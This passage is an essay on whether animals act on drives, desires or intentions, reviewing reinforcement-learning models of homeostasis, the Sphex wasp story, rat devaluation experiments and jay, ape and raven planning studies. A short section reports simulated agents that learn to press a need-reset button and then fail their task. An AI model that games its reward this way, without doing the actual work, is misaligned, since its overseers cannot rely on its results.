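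An old objection to Hull's drive theory is that it has trouble explaining why animals work for things that reduce no drive, such as a light that predicts food. Reinforcement learning explains this, because the value of the food spreads to whatever reliably precedes it.

Learning also makes it possible for an animal to find something rewarding that doesn't meet its need. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to work a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. They propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much good a drink will do before the drink takes effect. This is quick, but it means that saccharin can be rewarding although it contains no energy.

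### Dithering

Always serving the largest deficit works badly when two needs are nearly equal. Suppose the fox is slightly more thirsty than hungry, and the stream is far from the voles. It walks to the stream and drinks until its thirst is just below its hunger. It then walks to the voles, eats until its hunger is just below its thirst, and walks back, so it spends most of the day walking. This rapid switching between goals is called *dithering*.

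In *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015) note that always serving the strongest motivation is provably the best strategy when switching has no penalty. In their simulations of an animal that has to travel between food and water, the best strategies included *cross-inhibition*, in which each motivation weakens the other. If thirst is slightly stronger than hunger, cross-inhibition widens the difference, so the animal drinks for longer before it leaves.

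A simpler remedy is to use different thresholds for starting and stopping, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. Rohlfshagen and Bryson call this a latch in *Flexible latching* (2010). They simulated agents that could eat, drink, groom each other and explore, but that groomed and explored only when they needed neither food nor drink. Agents began eating or drinking when their store of food or drink fell below 200 units. Those without a latch stopped as soon as the store was back at 200. Over 5,000 time steps, they averaged 443 steps of eating and 443 of drinking, and never groomed or explored. Agents that continued until the store reached 300 units ate and drank slightly more, groomed for 468 steps and explored for 2,037.

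A latch can also make an agent persist too long with one activity. If its food disappears when it is one mouthful short of 300, a latched agent will cross the world to find that mouthful. When Rohlfshagen and Bryson interrupted each activity three times, the time spent exploring fell from 2,037 steps to 57. When they then let the agents reconsider their priorities after each interruption, it rose back to 1,458 steps.

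An agent with this flexible latch sticks to what it is doing, ignores small changes in its other needs, and reconsiders when circumstances change. People with intentions do much the same. But the agent's persistence consists entirely of a second threshold, and it has no thoughts about what it will do later. Persistence on its own is therefore poor evidence of an intention. (Philosophers who say that intentions are stable usually have more than this in mind.)

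Real animals persist too. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave hungry and thirsty mice repeated choices between liquid food and water from two spouts that were equally easy to reach. The mice chose the same thing many times in a row and then suddenly switched, whereas a mouse that always served its greater need would have alternated regularly once its hunger and thirst were level. When their needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than their needs did.

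The switches seemed to be partly random. In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, the animal stands between equally attractive food and water and dies because it has no reason to prefer either. Randomness gives one answer to the puzzle, since random variation in the animal's brain activity would break the tie.

Richman and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the neurons they recorded carried information about the mouse's next choice before the trial began. They describe this as a persistent goal state. It resembles an intention to drink in that it guides what the mouse does and outlasts small changes in thirst. But they model it as a state that drifts at random over a landscape whose shape depends on the mouse's needs. This is more like a switch that sometimes flips at random than like a decision, although the experiment doesn't rule out that mice also make decisions.

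### The wasp that repeats itself

If a creature's present drives and perceptions alone determine what it does, it should do the same thing again when put back in the same situation. For sixty years, the favourite example in cognitive science has been the digger wasp *Sphex*.

A *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. According to the version Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter once did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour. Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, particularly to illustrate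 the fear that human beings might be the same sort of mechanism with a longer routine. The book chapter *Animals and Rational Agency* presents the story as true and as showing that the wasp's apparent foresight was rigid behaviour. O'Brien likewise remarks that *Sphex* notoriously fails to adapt to obstacles.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had never supported it. Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who devised the test, reported in 1879 that one wasp had repeated the routine forty times. But when he tested wasps of the same species from another colony, they took the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested an American *Sphex*, which gave up the routine after four moves on two occasions and after seven on another. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable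 source, a popular biology book from 1931, mentioned it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

In the best test that Keijzer found, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different places each. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and dragged the prey in, five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition is therefore quite common but not universal. It may also be sensible, since Brockmann thought that going in first was almost certainly an adaptation to the risk that prey would get stuck in the burrow.

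Wasps can also do things that a creature guided only by present drives and perceptions could not. Keijzer describes work from around 1940 by Gerard Baerends on *Ammophila*, a related wasp that looks after several nests at once. She visits each nest without prey and inspects it. What she finds determines how many caterpillars she brings later that day or the next, so she must carry some record of a nest she can no longer see. We could describe this as a separate drive for each nest, set to a level by the inspection, but those drives would then partly serve as memory.

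None of this shows that wasps have intentions, since a wasp that breaks the routine on the fifth attempt may only have become less responsive to the sight of the entrance. But the wasp, the standard real example of a creature moved only by its drives, doesn't fit that description well, so philosophers who want such an example should probably invent one.

### Sterelny on drives and desires

Sterelny doubts that a creature with desires would do better than one with drives. As Spurrett explains, Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by having preferences about drinks when it could simply feel thirsty.

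Sterelny thinks that animals need something like beliefs because the outside world is often misleading. For example, some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that respond. A firefly that relied on several kinds of evidence would be harder to fool. Inside the body, however, all the parts benefit if the animal survives. False signals from the stomach to the brain would bring no benefit, so evolution should make the signals of hunger and thirst clear and reliable. If they are reliable, a built-in ranking of drives may be enough for the animal to select what to do.

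Spurrett replies that internal signals can only be so reliable. The experiments with water and saccharin seem to support this. If the brain has to estimate from taste what a drink will do for the body, then some of its information about the body's needs comes from outside, where cues can be misleading. Spurrett also argues that an animal with beliefs about many things would benefit from tracking how much each of those things is worth to it.

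Sterelny thinks preferences have some advantages. They free an animal from depending on immediate good or bad feelings, help it choose among many possible acts, and let it cope with needs its ancestors never had. They also let it take several motives into account at once. In a drive system, according to Sterelny, only the strongest drive influences what the animal does.

This last claim doesn't seem right for drive systems in general. Suppose the fox is 4 short of food, 3 short of rest and 3 short of safety. A meal reduces its hunger by 2, while going to its den reduces both its tiredness and its danger by 2. If the strongest drive won, the fox would eat. On Keramati and Gutkin's formula, eating brings a reward of 1.14 and going to the den brings 1.59, so the two weaker drives together outweigh hunger. Spurrett complains that Sterelny says very little to justify the claim, and *The benefits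 of rule following* also finds Sterelny's account not fully successful.

Sterelny could answer that a fox that compares the effects of different acts on all of its needs already has simple preferences. Whether this is right depends on how the fox does it. If it has merely learned from experience that going to the den pays when it feels like this, it is still acting on drives. But Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version of their agent that predicts what each act will lead to and then works out how far that outcome would reduce its drives. This agent represents outcomes and chooses between acts in the light of its expectations, so it has something very like desires, even though it never wants anything except to be fed, rested and safe. The difference between a drive and a desire is a difference in how a creature chooses, and a creature with desires may still have no ends beyond its needs.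 (Experiments on hungry and sated rats try to establish which kind of learning an animal is relying on.)

A pure drive system can thus hunt, flee, sleep, stick to one thing at a time, weigh its needs against each other and, if it learns, prepare for regular events. But there seem to be two kinds of behaviour it can't produce.

A creature moved only by its needs would have difficulty preparing for something new. A boat-builder who digs a well in May may never have seen the stream dry up in August and may only have heard about it from a neighbour. A creature that learns from reductions in its own drives, such as thirst, would first have to go thirsty in August, probably several times, and even then it would need some signal in May to prompt it to dig.

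Such a creature also has little reason to act once its needs are met. At the set points the total drive is zero, so no act can reduce it, and every act that disturbs the body brings a negative reward. A fox of this kind that is fed, rested and safe would just lie still until it got hungry, whereas the boat-builder does most of her work in that state. A defender of drives can add a need to explore or play, and real foxes may well have both. That would get the fox moving, but it wouldn't explain why it would spend two years on the same thing.

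### Artificial agents with needs

Researchers have built many artificial agents on these principles, some with added needs of this kind. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a design in which each need has its own learning sub-agent, and the sub-agents compete over what the whole agent does next. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), one agent's needs depend partly on another's state, so a creature moved only by its needs doesn't have to be selfish.

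An agent's needs can be designed so that they conflict and following a single drive would not work well. Grimbly (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, put agents in a small grid with two squares of food and two of water. They die if their food or water runs out, but standing on a water square gradually suffocates them, so relieving thirst makes another need worse. The agents also have limited attention to divide among the signals they receive, and Grimbly compares ways of dividing it.

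*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) uses a larger world called ForageWorld, in which agents look for food and water, get tired and avoid predators. At each step, an agent receives a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, drink and energy are all above half of their maximum, and loses 0.2 for each one that is below half. This measure is cruder than distance from a set point, because the penalty is the same whether the agent's food is just below half or nearly gone. The study tests whether agents trained this way learn to plan implicitly, without an explicit model of what their actions lead to. If they do, agents rewarded only for meeting their needs can still do some planning, and the limits described above apply more to simple drive systems than to everything that training on needs can produce.

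Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can relieve its needs directly. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for which they received an ordinary reward. They also had three artificial needs, to explore, to grasp things and to open things, and received a further reward whenever the sum of the squares of these needs fell. In some runs, Metoyer gave them an extra action that only reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without it and 0 of 20 with it.

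The agents' best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and then finish the task, but they went on choosing almost at random. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the rewards for relieving needs can't add up to more than the total drive at the start, which was 0.75, so an agent that failed at the task could never earn more than that. An agent that reached the goal could earn more in all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for each task. Perhaps a random agent resets its needs so often that little relief is left to earn from keys and doors. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough to make the agents learn the first task in every run.

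Metoyer makes no claim about animals. The result partly reflects the learning algorithm, but it illustrates how a drive differs from a desire. A need to open things is only a number, and pressing the reset button lowers it just as well as opening a door. Someone who wanted the door open would not get what they wanted by pressing the button, because the door would still be shut.

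## Experiments on whether animals act only on present needs

After a few sessions of getting food pellets for pressing a lever, a rat presses readily whenever it is hungry. This behavior fits two explanations. The rat may press because it expects a pellet and wants one. Or hunger and the sight of the lever may simply set off the pressing, and the pellets matter only because earlier ones strengthened this reaction.

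Psychologists have found ways to tell these possibilities apart. They have also tested whether animals can provide for needs they do not yet have. This is a separate question, because a creature could have a clear idea of what it is working for and still act only on its present needs.

### Spoiling the pellets

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed how much rats wanted a food without letting them learn anything new about the lever that produced it. They trained hungry rats to press the lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for and the others averse to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the rats had worked for sucrose pellets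 and were made averse with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting food, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

The lever no longer produced pellets during the test, which matters because otherwise a rat could have pressed, tasted something nasty and pressed less the next time. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are nasty. Feeling ill doesn't explain the difference, because the other rats had been ill too, and later tests showed that they disliked the free food about as much as these rats disliked the pellets.

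Psychologists use this procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, to identify *goal-directed action*, which is behaviour that depends on what the animal has learned about the behaviour's outcome and on how much the animal values that outcome now.

Adams found in 1982 that rats given much more training kept pressing the lever even after they had come to dislike the pellets. Many psychologists concluded that long practice turns a goal-directed action into a *habit*, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press regardless of its outcome. A person who sets off for the office on a Saturday out of habit is doing something similar.

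This shift to habit does not always occur. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019), many studies find that actions do not become habitual even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), 44 rats worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions, and they still pressed less just after having alcohol than just after having sugar water. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people by overtraining them and failed each time.

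Experimenters can also misidentify habits. They infer that an action is a habit when devaluing its outcome doesn't change the behaviour, but the behaviour also won't change if they haven't really devalued the outcome. For example, someone who has eaten a few crisps and would happily eat more will keep working for crisps. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

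So we learn a lot if an animal stops working for something it no longer wants, and much less if it carries on. Animals have also worked less for unwanted rewards in other set-ups. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes' access to the flavour of drink they had been earning than after the same access to another flavour.

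### What a rat learns by eating when it is full

Feeding a rat until it is full is a more direct test of whether needs impose tasks than making it ill, because it changes the rat's need rather than what the rat thinks of the food. According to Hull's drive theory, a full rat should press the lever less because it has less drive.

In 1992 Bernard Balleine tested whether rats' present hunger determines how much they work for food. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let half of them eat freely before testing them all with the lever disconnected, so that pressing it delivered no pellets. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones, unless they had eaten these pellets on a full stomach before the training began, in which case they pressed less.

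In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) repeated the experiment with thirst. Half of the 32 rats worked for a lemon-flavoured starch solution and half for sugar water with a little quinine. Each rat tasted its drink beforehand, either when thirsty or when not, and all were thirsty when they learned to press. Eight rats then took the test in each of four conditions. The last column gives their presses in the test, when no drink came, as a percentage of those in the last training session.

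| When the rat first tasted the drink | State at the test | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group pressed reliably less than the rest. Thirst alone can't explain this, because both groups that were not thirsty would then have pressed less. It also can't be that training simply attached a high value to pressing, since then neither group would have pressed less. The early tasting can't have taught the rats anything about the lever, because they had not yet used it. It could have taught them that the drink isn't worth much to a rat that isn't thirsty. They apparently applied this later, when they knew how to get the drink and no longer needed it.

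Lopez and colleagues then trained 36 thirsty rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had previously tasted one drink when thirsty and the other when not. When tested after unlimited access to water, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had previously tasted when not thirsty. A general loss of drive could not produce this result, because each rat was equally unthirsty whichever action it took.

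Dickinson and Balleine call this process *incentive learning*. According to their 1994 review, *Motivational control of goal directed action*, needs do not directly influence actions that depend on knowledge of their outcomes. The animal has to experience an outcome in a given state to learn how good it is in that state. On this account, hunger makes the pellet taste better, the rat learns how good pellets are when it is hungry, and this gives it a reason to press. The goal still comes from the need, but the need doesn't impose the task directly.

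Dickinson and Gerard Dawson taught hungry rats to get sugar water with one action and dry pellets with another, and then made them thirsty. Although the rats needed a drink and knew how to get one, they did not favour the action that had brought the sugar water unless they had previously had both the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty. The LessWrong post *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* compares this to children who skip a meal, get grumpy instead of hungry, and are shocked at the first bite by how much they wanted the food.

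A past need can outweigh a present advantage. Seed, Clayton and colleagues, in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, describe starlings that learned to peck a blue key when hungry and a red key when partly full. The blue key brought food after 15 seconds and the red one after 10. When the birds later had a choice, they chose blue, although the timing of their pecks showed that they knew both delays. They seem to have valued each key according to how much they had needed food when they learned to peck it. Locusts choose between grass smells in a similar way, apparently because the smell they learned when hungry seems stronger to them.

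### The last step before eating

When Balleine's rats were full, they kept pressing the lever as though they were hungry, but they did not push open the flap in front of the food tray. Their fullness affected the last step at once, but not the step before it.

In a later experiment, Balleine and others taught rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for a pellet. Feeding the rats until they were full reduced the second action immediately. It reduced the first only if the rats had also tasted the pellets when full. Balleine and colleagues found the same pattern with illness in 2005. Sixteen rats pulled a chain and pressed a lever, in one order or the other, for sugar water. Half received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after the session. The other half received it six hours later, when it would not put them off the sugar water. The next day, the rats injected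 straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In a follow-up, letting the rats taste the sugar water again reduced the first action too.

These results help explain some apparently contrary evidence. In the early 1990s, Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a food after it made them ill once, even though they had not tasted it again. This seemed to show that incentive learning was unnecessary. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's rats did not have to push open a flap, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was one step closer to getting the food. When Balleine and others removed the flap from their own apparatus, lever pressing also became directly sensitive to hunger.

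Some needs affect behavior the first time an animal has them. The LessWrong post describes an experiment in which Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge raised rats that had never lacked salt. Whenever a small stick came out of the wall, a device squirted disgustingly salty water into the rat's mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the stick. The researchers then injected the rats with something that induces a craving for salt. The next time the stick appeared, without any salt water, the rats ran over and gnawed at it.

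The post suggests that bodily needs act directly on what an animal expects in the next few seconds, but not on what it expects after several more steps. Dickinson's own experience fits this. On holiday in Sicily, he was sick after eating watermelon and drinking too much wine. The next morning he happily set off to buy more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he saw the stalls.

If this is right, asking whether a creature is driven by its needs is too simple. A fox's hunger might directly make it pounce on a vole it can smell, while its walk to the field depends on what it has learned about how good voles are. Perhaps it would walk to the field even when full, and then not pounce.

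Incentive learning may also explain some apparent habits. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that after long training, even rats that had tasted the pellets when full went on pressing when full. This depended on how often they had eaten the pellets when hungry, not on how much they had practised pressing. These rats also pressed less when full if they had eaten the pellets more times in that state. They may have been pressing because they had learned to value the pellets highly, not out of habit.

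### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed conditions for explaining an animal's actions by its beliefs and desires. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they call such an explanation "intentional", meaning that the action depends on states that are about something, not that the animal has decided to do it.

To show that an animal acts on an intention, researchers need evidence that it desires an outcome and believes the action will bring it about. Seed and colleagues state these two criteria in terms of behaviour. To meet the *goal criterion*, an animal must change its behaviour as soon as the value of the goal changes, before it has experienced the new consequences of acting. To meet the *instrumental criterion*, it must be able to change or stop its behaviour if the action no longer causes the outcome. The rats that pressed less for spoiled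 pellets met the goal criterion.

Behaviour that fails the instrumental criterion is surprisingly easy to find. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept running towards a food bowl that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated. If they had believed that running towards the bowl would get them the food, they should have given up that belief.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks did get food about 30% of the time, which may have been enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered with a pigeon that had learned that a small lit shape meant food. When they changed the setup so that pecking the shape cancelled the food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. The shape was then followed by food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. This happened twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting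 food when it didn't peck should have weakened that belief, but this food started it pecking again. This is good evidence that the pigeon wasn't acting on such a belief, though it doesn't establish that every chick was doing the same thing.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment tests a single belief on its own. If an animal doesn't change its behaviour, we can always suppose that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson agree. In their own field, someone who didn't know about incentive learning might make hungry rats thirsty, see no change in how they worked for sugar water, and wrongly conclude that the rats had no desires. But Heyes and Dickinson reply that we still need some conditions under which we would reject an explanation by beliefs and desires. Otherwise, we could equally well say that sunflowers want to face the sun.

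The remaining dispute was about evolution. Allen and Bekoff wanted to take account of an animal's natural history, and thought an animal might have beliefs even if those beliefs did not produce action by practical reasoning. Heyes and Dickinson objected that evolution can make completely unthinking behaviour look rational in the situations an animal normally encounters. To find out whether the animal itself is being rational, we have to put it in a situation where the usual connections no longer hold, as they did with the pigeon.

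This seems right as a method, but the criteria may be too strict as a definition. Seed and colleagues discuss a lost honeybee that recognises a landmark, works out the direction and distance to its hive, and flies straight there by a route it has never taken. This is more than a trained response to a landmark. But the bee probably has no concept of causation, so it probably doesn't believe that flying this way will cause it to reach the hive. It appears to have a goal and relevant information without the kind of belief that Heyes and Dickinson require.

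An animal that meets both criteria may still be learning by association. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, hold that associations can capture the psychology of belief and desire. For example, the thought of a goal might call to mind the action that once achieved it. So even if a rat learns only by association, it may still want a pellet, depending on what it associates with what.

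### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

The rats in these experiments were working for something they could get within seconds. The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* holds that animals other than humans can act only on present needs, because they cannot detach themselves from the present to consider their future drives. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, say that disproving this hypothesis has become the gold standard for research on animal planning.

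Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, but they may still be acting only on present needs. Osvath (2010), in *Planning Primates*, points out that inherited mechanisms could trigger hoarding, hibernation and nest building without the animal thinking about the future. Memory doesn't rule this out either, since a memory can have the function of helping an animal in the future without being about the future. As explained in the previous section, even a creature moved only by its needs can learn to prepare for regular events. A good test therefore requires an animal that does not currently have the need in question and has not already learned through reward what to do about it.

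Many researchers are interested in the hypothesis because they think planning requires *mental time travel*, in which one imagines a future situation as if living through it. Osvath describes a man known as K.C., who, after a motorcycle accident, could not recall a single episode of his life. His mind was also blank when he tried to think about his future. But he could still talk, play computer games and find the right kitchen utensils. His case suggests that remembering and imagining episodes are closely linked, and that a person can do many things without either ability.

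Some evidence against the hypothesis comes from mammals other than apes. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) summarises a study in which squirrel monkeys that were not thirsty acted on their future thirst, while rats did not. But most of the debate has been about birds that store food and about apes and ravens that keep tools.

### Breakfast for jays

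Caroline Raby and others published the best-known test in 2007. Eight California scrub-jays spent successive mornings in one of two rooms. In one room they got breakfast, and in the other they got nothing for two hours. They could eat freely for the rest of each day, but the food was powdered, so they could not store it. On the sixth evening they unexpectedly received whole food items and could store them in both rooms. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that on average they put about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other (p = 0.02).

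In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, but always one kind of food in one room and a different kind in the other. When they got the chance to store food, they tended to put in each room the kind it did not usually have. Since this was their first and only chance to store food in these rooms, they could not have learned from earlier rewards where to put it.

Sérgio Correia and others tested a change of appetite more directly, also in 2007. A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food loses interest in that food but not in others. The experimenters fed jays one food before letting them store food, and then fed some of them a different food before letting them recover what they had stored. These birds came to store more of the first food, although they were tired of it when they stored it and would want it only later. Lucy Cheke and Nicola Clayton reported similar results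 with Eurasian jays.

In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) set out two ways to explain these results without planning. The first applies to Correia's experiment, in which the jays stored and recovered food several times. When a jay recovered food it wanted, it might have remembered storing that food and become more inclined to store it again, without anticipating what it would want later.

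This can't explain Raby's results, but jays might tend to store each food where they have found less of it. A bird that spreads its food evenly is less likely to lose it all to one thief. Wild American crows, for instance, carry walnuts up to 2 kilometres from the tree before hiding them. A jay with this tendency would store food in the room where it had been given no breakfast, even if it didn't anticipate the next day.

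Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and even spreading would lead to opposite results. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation, while the food alternated between peanuts (P) and macadamia nuts (M). One bird's schedule might be:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |
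| Food | P | M | P | M | P | M | P | M | P | M |

The test took place on day 9. A jay that expected macadamias in room A the next day should have stored peanuts there. But the jays had received peanuts in room A twice and macadamias only once, so a jay that spread its food evenly should have stored macadamias there.

The six jays did neither. Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models, and the one that best explained the results was that each bird stored its own favourite food regardless of the room. This model had a probability of 0.997, against at most 0.0014 for planning. In case the schedule had been too hard to remember, they ran a simpler version in which the rooms had either food or no food. Again, the birds distributed their stores evenly.

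I would be wrong to infer from this that jays don't plan.

 

One of the six birds stored nothing and another stored a single item, so the experiment could hardly have detected a modest effect. Even so, the experiment means that the earlier results need better support.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, simulated a jay that stores food without planning. It becomes hungry for particular foods, remembers what it stored where and how long ago, and has a tendency to store each food in each place. This tendency grows slowly when the bird is in a place and hungry for that food. It also grows when the bird recovers food there, and shrinks when the food has rotted or disappeared. In Raby's experiment, such a jay would become more inclined to store food in the room where it had been hungry. Its past hunger would explain this,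 so it would not need to consider its future hunger.

The simulated birds reproduced the findings of 28 published experiments. An alternative model, which replayed past events to predict what would happen next, did no better. The findings can therefore be explained without mental time travel, but jays may still have it, since both models fit. Clayton worked on both the simulations and the original studies by Raby and Correia, so this is not just a dispute between the experimenters and their critics.

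Brea and colleagues also found that their simulations reproduced the main statistical results only about half the time when they used as many birds as the real experiments, and 85–90% of the time when they used ten times as many. The small number of birds may explain why a recent attempt to repeat the breakfast experiment with six Canada jays failed. It should also make us cautious about the successes, since eight birds is also a small sample.

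### Tools for the next day

The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf has objected that even if scrub-jays prepare for the future, they do so only when storing food. Apes don't naturally store food or tools for long periods, so their behaviour is harder to attribute to a specialised instinct.

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a reward. They then let the apes choose from several tools while the reward was out of reach, and made them wait in another room. The apes took suitable tools with them and brought them back an hour later more often than would be expected by chance. In an overnight version, the apes had to keep the tool for 14 hours. Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* describes apes taking a hook to their sleeping quarters and using it the next morning to reach a hanging bottle of juice.

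Later experiments made the choice harder. According to *Why might animals remember?* (2024), chimpanzees and orangutans sometimes chose a tool for later use over an immediate reward. Santino, a chimpanzee at a Swedish zoo, collected stones and hid them near where visitors would stand, apparently to throw later. Osvath's evidence comes from a decade of observation, without experimental controls, but the case is interesting because throwing stones at visitors doesn't meet any obvious bodily need.

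Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath extended this research to five ravens in 2017. The ravens learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token for food. They later picked out the stone or the token from other objects and kept it for up to 17 hours. They also gave up a small immediate reward for it. Ravens store food in the wild, but they don't naturally use tools or barter, so Suddendorf's objection about jays doesn't seem to apply to this result.

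Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied in the same year that the ravens might simply have liked the stone and the token, because training had associated these objects, but not the others, with food. A raven could therefore prefer the stone without thinking about when it would next see the box, just as someone can pick up a coin from the pavement without planning to buy anything.

Johan Lind supported this explanation in 2018 with simulations of both the ape and the raven experiments. His learning model uses *conditioned reinforcement*, in which whatever leads to food gains value itself. A tool can become more valuable in this way than a small treat. The simulated animals matched the main patterns in the real results without representing any future event.

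Osvath and Kabadayi rejected the criticism. They had found that the ravens took account of how far in the future the event was, which a simple liking for the stone would not explain. This finding isn't decisive, because associative learning can also give less weight to a later reward. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) argues more generally that future-directed behaviour is hard to explain by associative learning alone. Lind's later simulations make that argument less convincing.

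A better test would offer several tools that had led to equally good rewards, but only one tool would be useful the next day. An animal that merely liked tools would have no reason to pick the right one. If it picked correctly on the first occasion, without cues that training had linked to that tool, Lind's explanation would be hard to defend.

An animal that fails such a test may still be able to plan. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) gave four- and five-year-olds and young adults a problem that needed two tools. The adults and many of the older children got the reward, but both children and adults struggled to select the two correct tools before starting, even though they can plan in other situations. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) describes the dispute about animal planning as still unresolved.

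### Goals, intentions and decisions

Outcome devaluation experiments give good evidence that rats have goals. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it has come to dislike is responding to what it expects from the lever and what it thinks of the food. In the terms used here, it has a desire and something like a belief. This doesn't show that the rat has an intention. It might want a pellet at each moment, and press because it does, without ever being settled on getting one.

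Looking further ahead doesn't by itself turn a desire into an intention. Even if Raby's jays foresaw a morning without breakfast, they could have stored food in the room because they wanted it to be there, without planning what they would do the next day. An animal that failed every test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis could still have intentions. For example, a cat stalking a bird because it is hungry now might be settled on catching it.

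An ape that keeps a hook overnight looks more like a creature with an intention, because it has to do something now, wait, and do something else later. To find out whether it has one, we would need to know what it does in between. If someone offered to swap the hook for a slightly better toy, would it refuse because it needed the hook in the morning? Would it turn down other activities that would keep it from the juice? The boat-builder does this when she turns down summer work. The ravens' and apes' willingness to forgo a treat is a step in this direction, but they made that choice when they picked up the tool, and the tool's learned value could explain it. (The next section discusses what an intention adds to a desire.)

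The evidence for decisions is even weaker, because animals can choose without deciding. Seed and colleagues describe Alex Kacelnik's *sequential choice model*, which treats a choice between two sources of food as a race. A starling takes a variable amount of time to respond to each source alone. When it meets both together, the two responses develop independently, and the bird makes whichever response is ready first, without comparing the sources.

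The model predicts that an animal will respond faster when choosing between options than when offered one alone, because the options race and only the winning times are observed. In the same way, one die averages 3.5, but the lower of two dice averages about 2.5. If the animal compared the options instead, we might expect choosing to take longer than responding to one alone. Kacelnik and others have found evidence for the faster responses in starlings, although some other data are hard to fit to the model.

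Dickinson says that a starling choosing in this way makes a choice without a decision. Kacelnik prefers to say that it makes a decision without evaluating the options when it chooses. They agree about what the bird does, so this is partly a dispute about words. But if a decision has to produce an intention, Dickinson's description is better, because the race can end with a peck without the bird ever forming an intention.

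Raby's jays may have been choosing in a similar way. They put about a quarter of their food in the room that already provided breakfast. A bird that had decided to stock the room without breakfast might have put everything there, though it might also have stored some food in the other room in case breakfast didn't come. A bird that was simply more likely to choose the room without breakfast each time it stored an item would produce the same division.

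## What an intention adds to a desire

A starling's choice between two keys is over once it has pecked one, but the boat-builder's decision in March left her with an intention that still affects what she does in June. It isn't obvious why she needs the intention. She still wants a boat and believes that bending planks is a way to get one, and she might seem to need nothing more to go out to the shed every morning.

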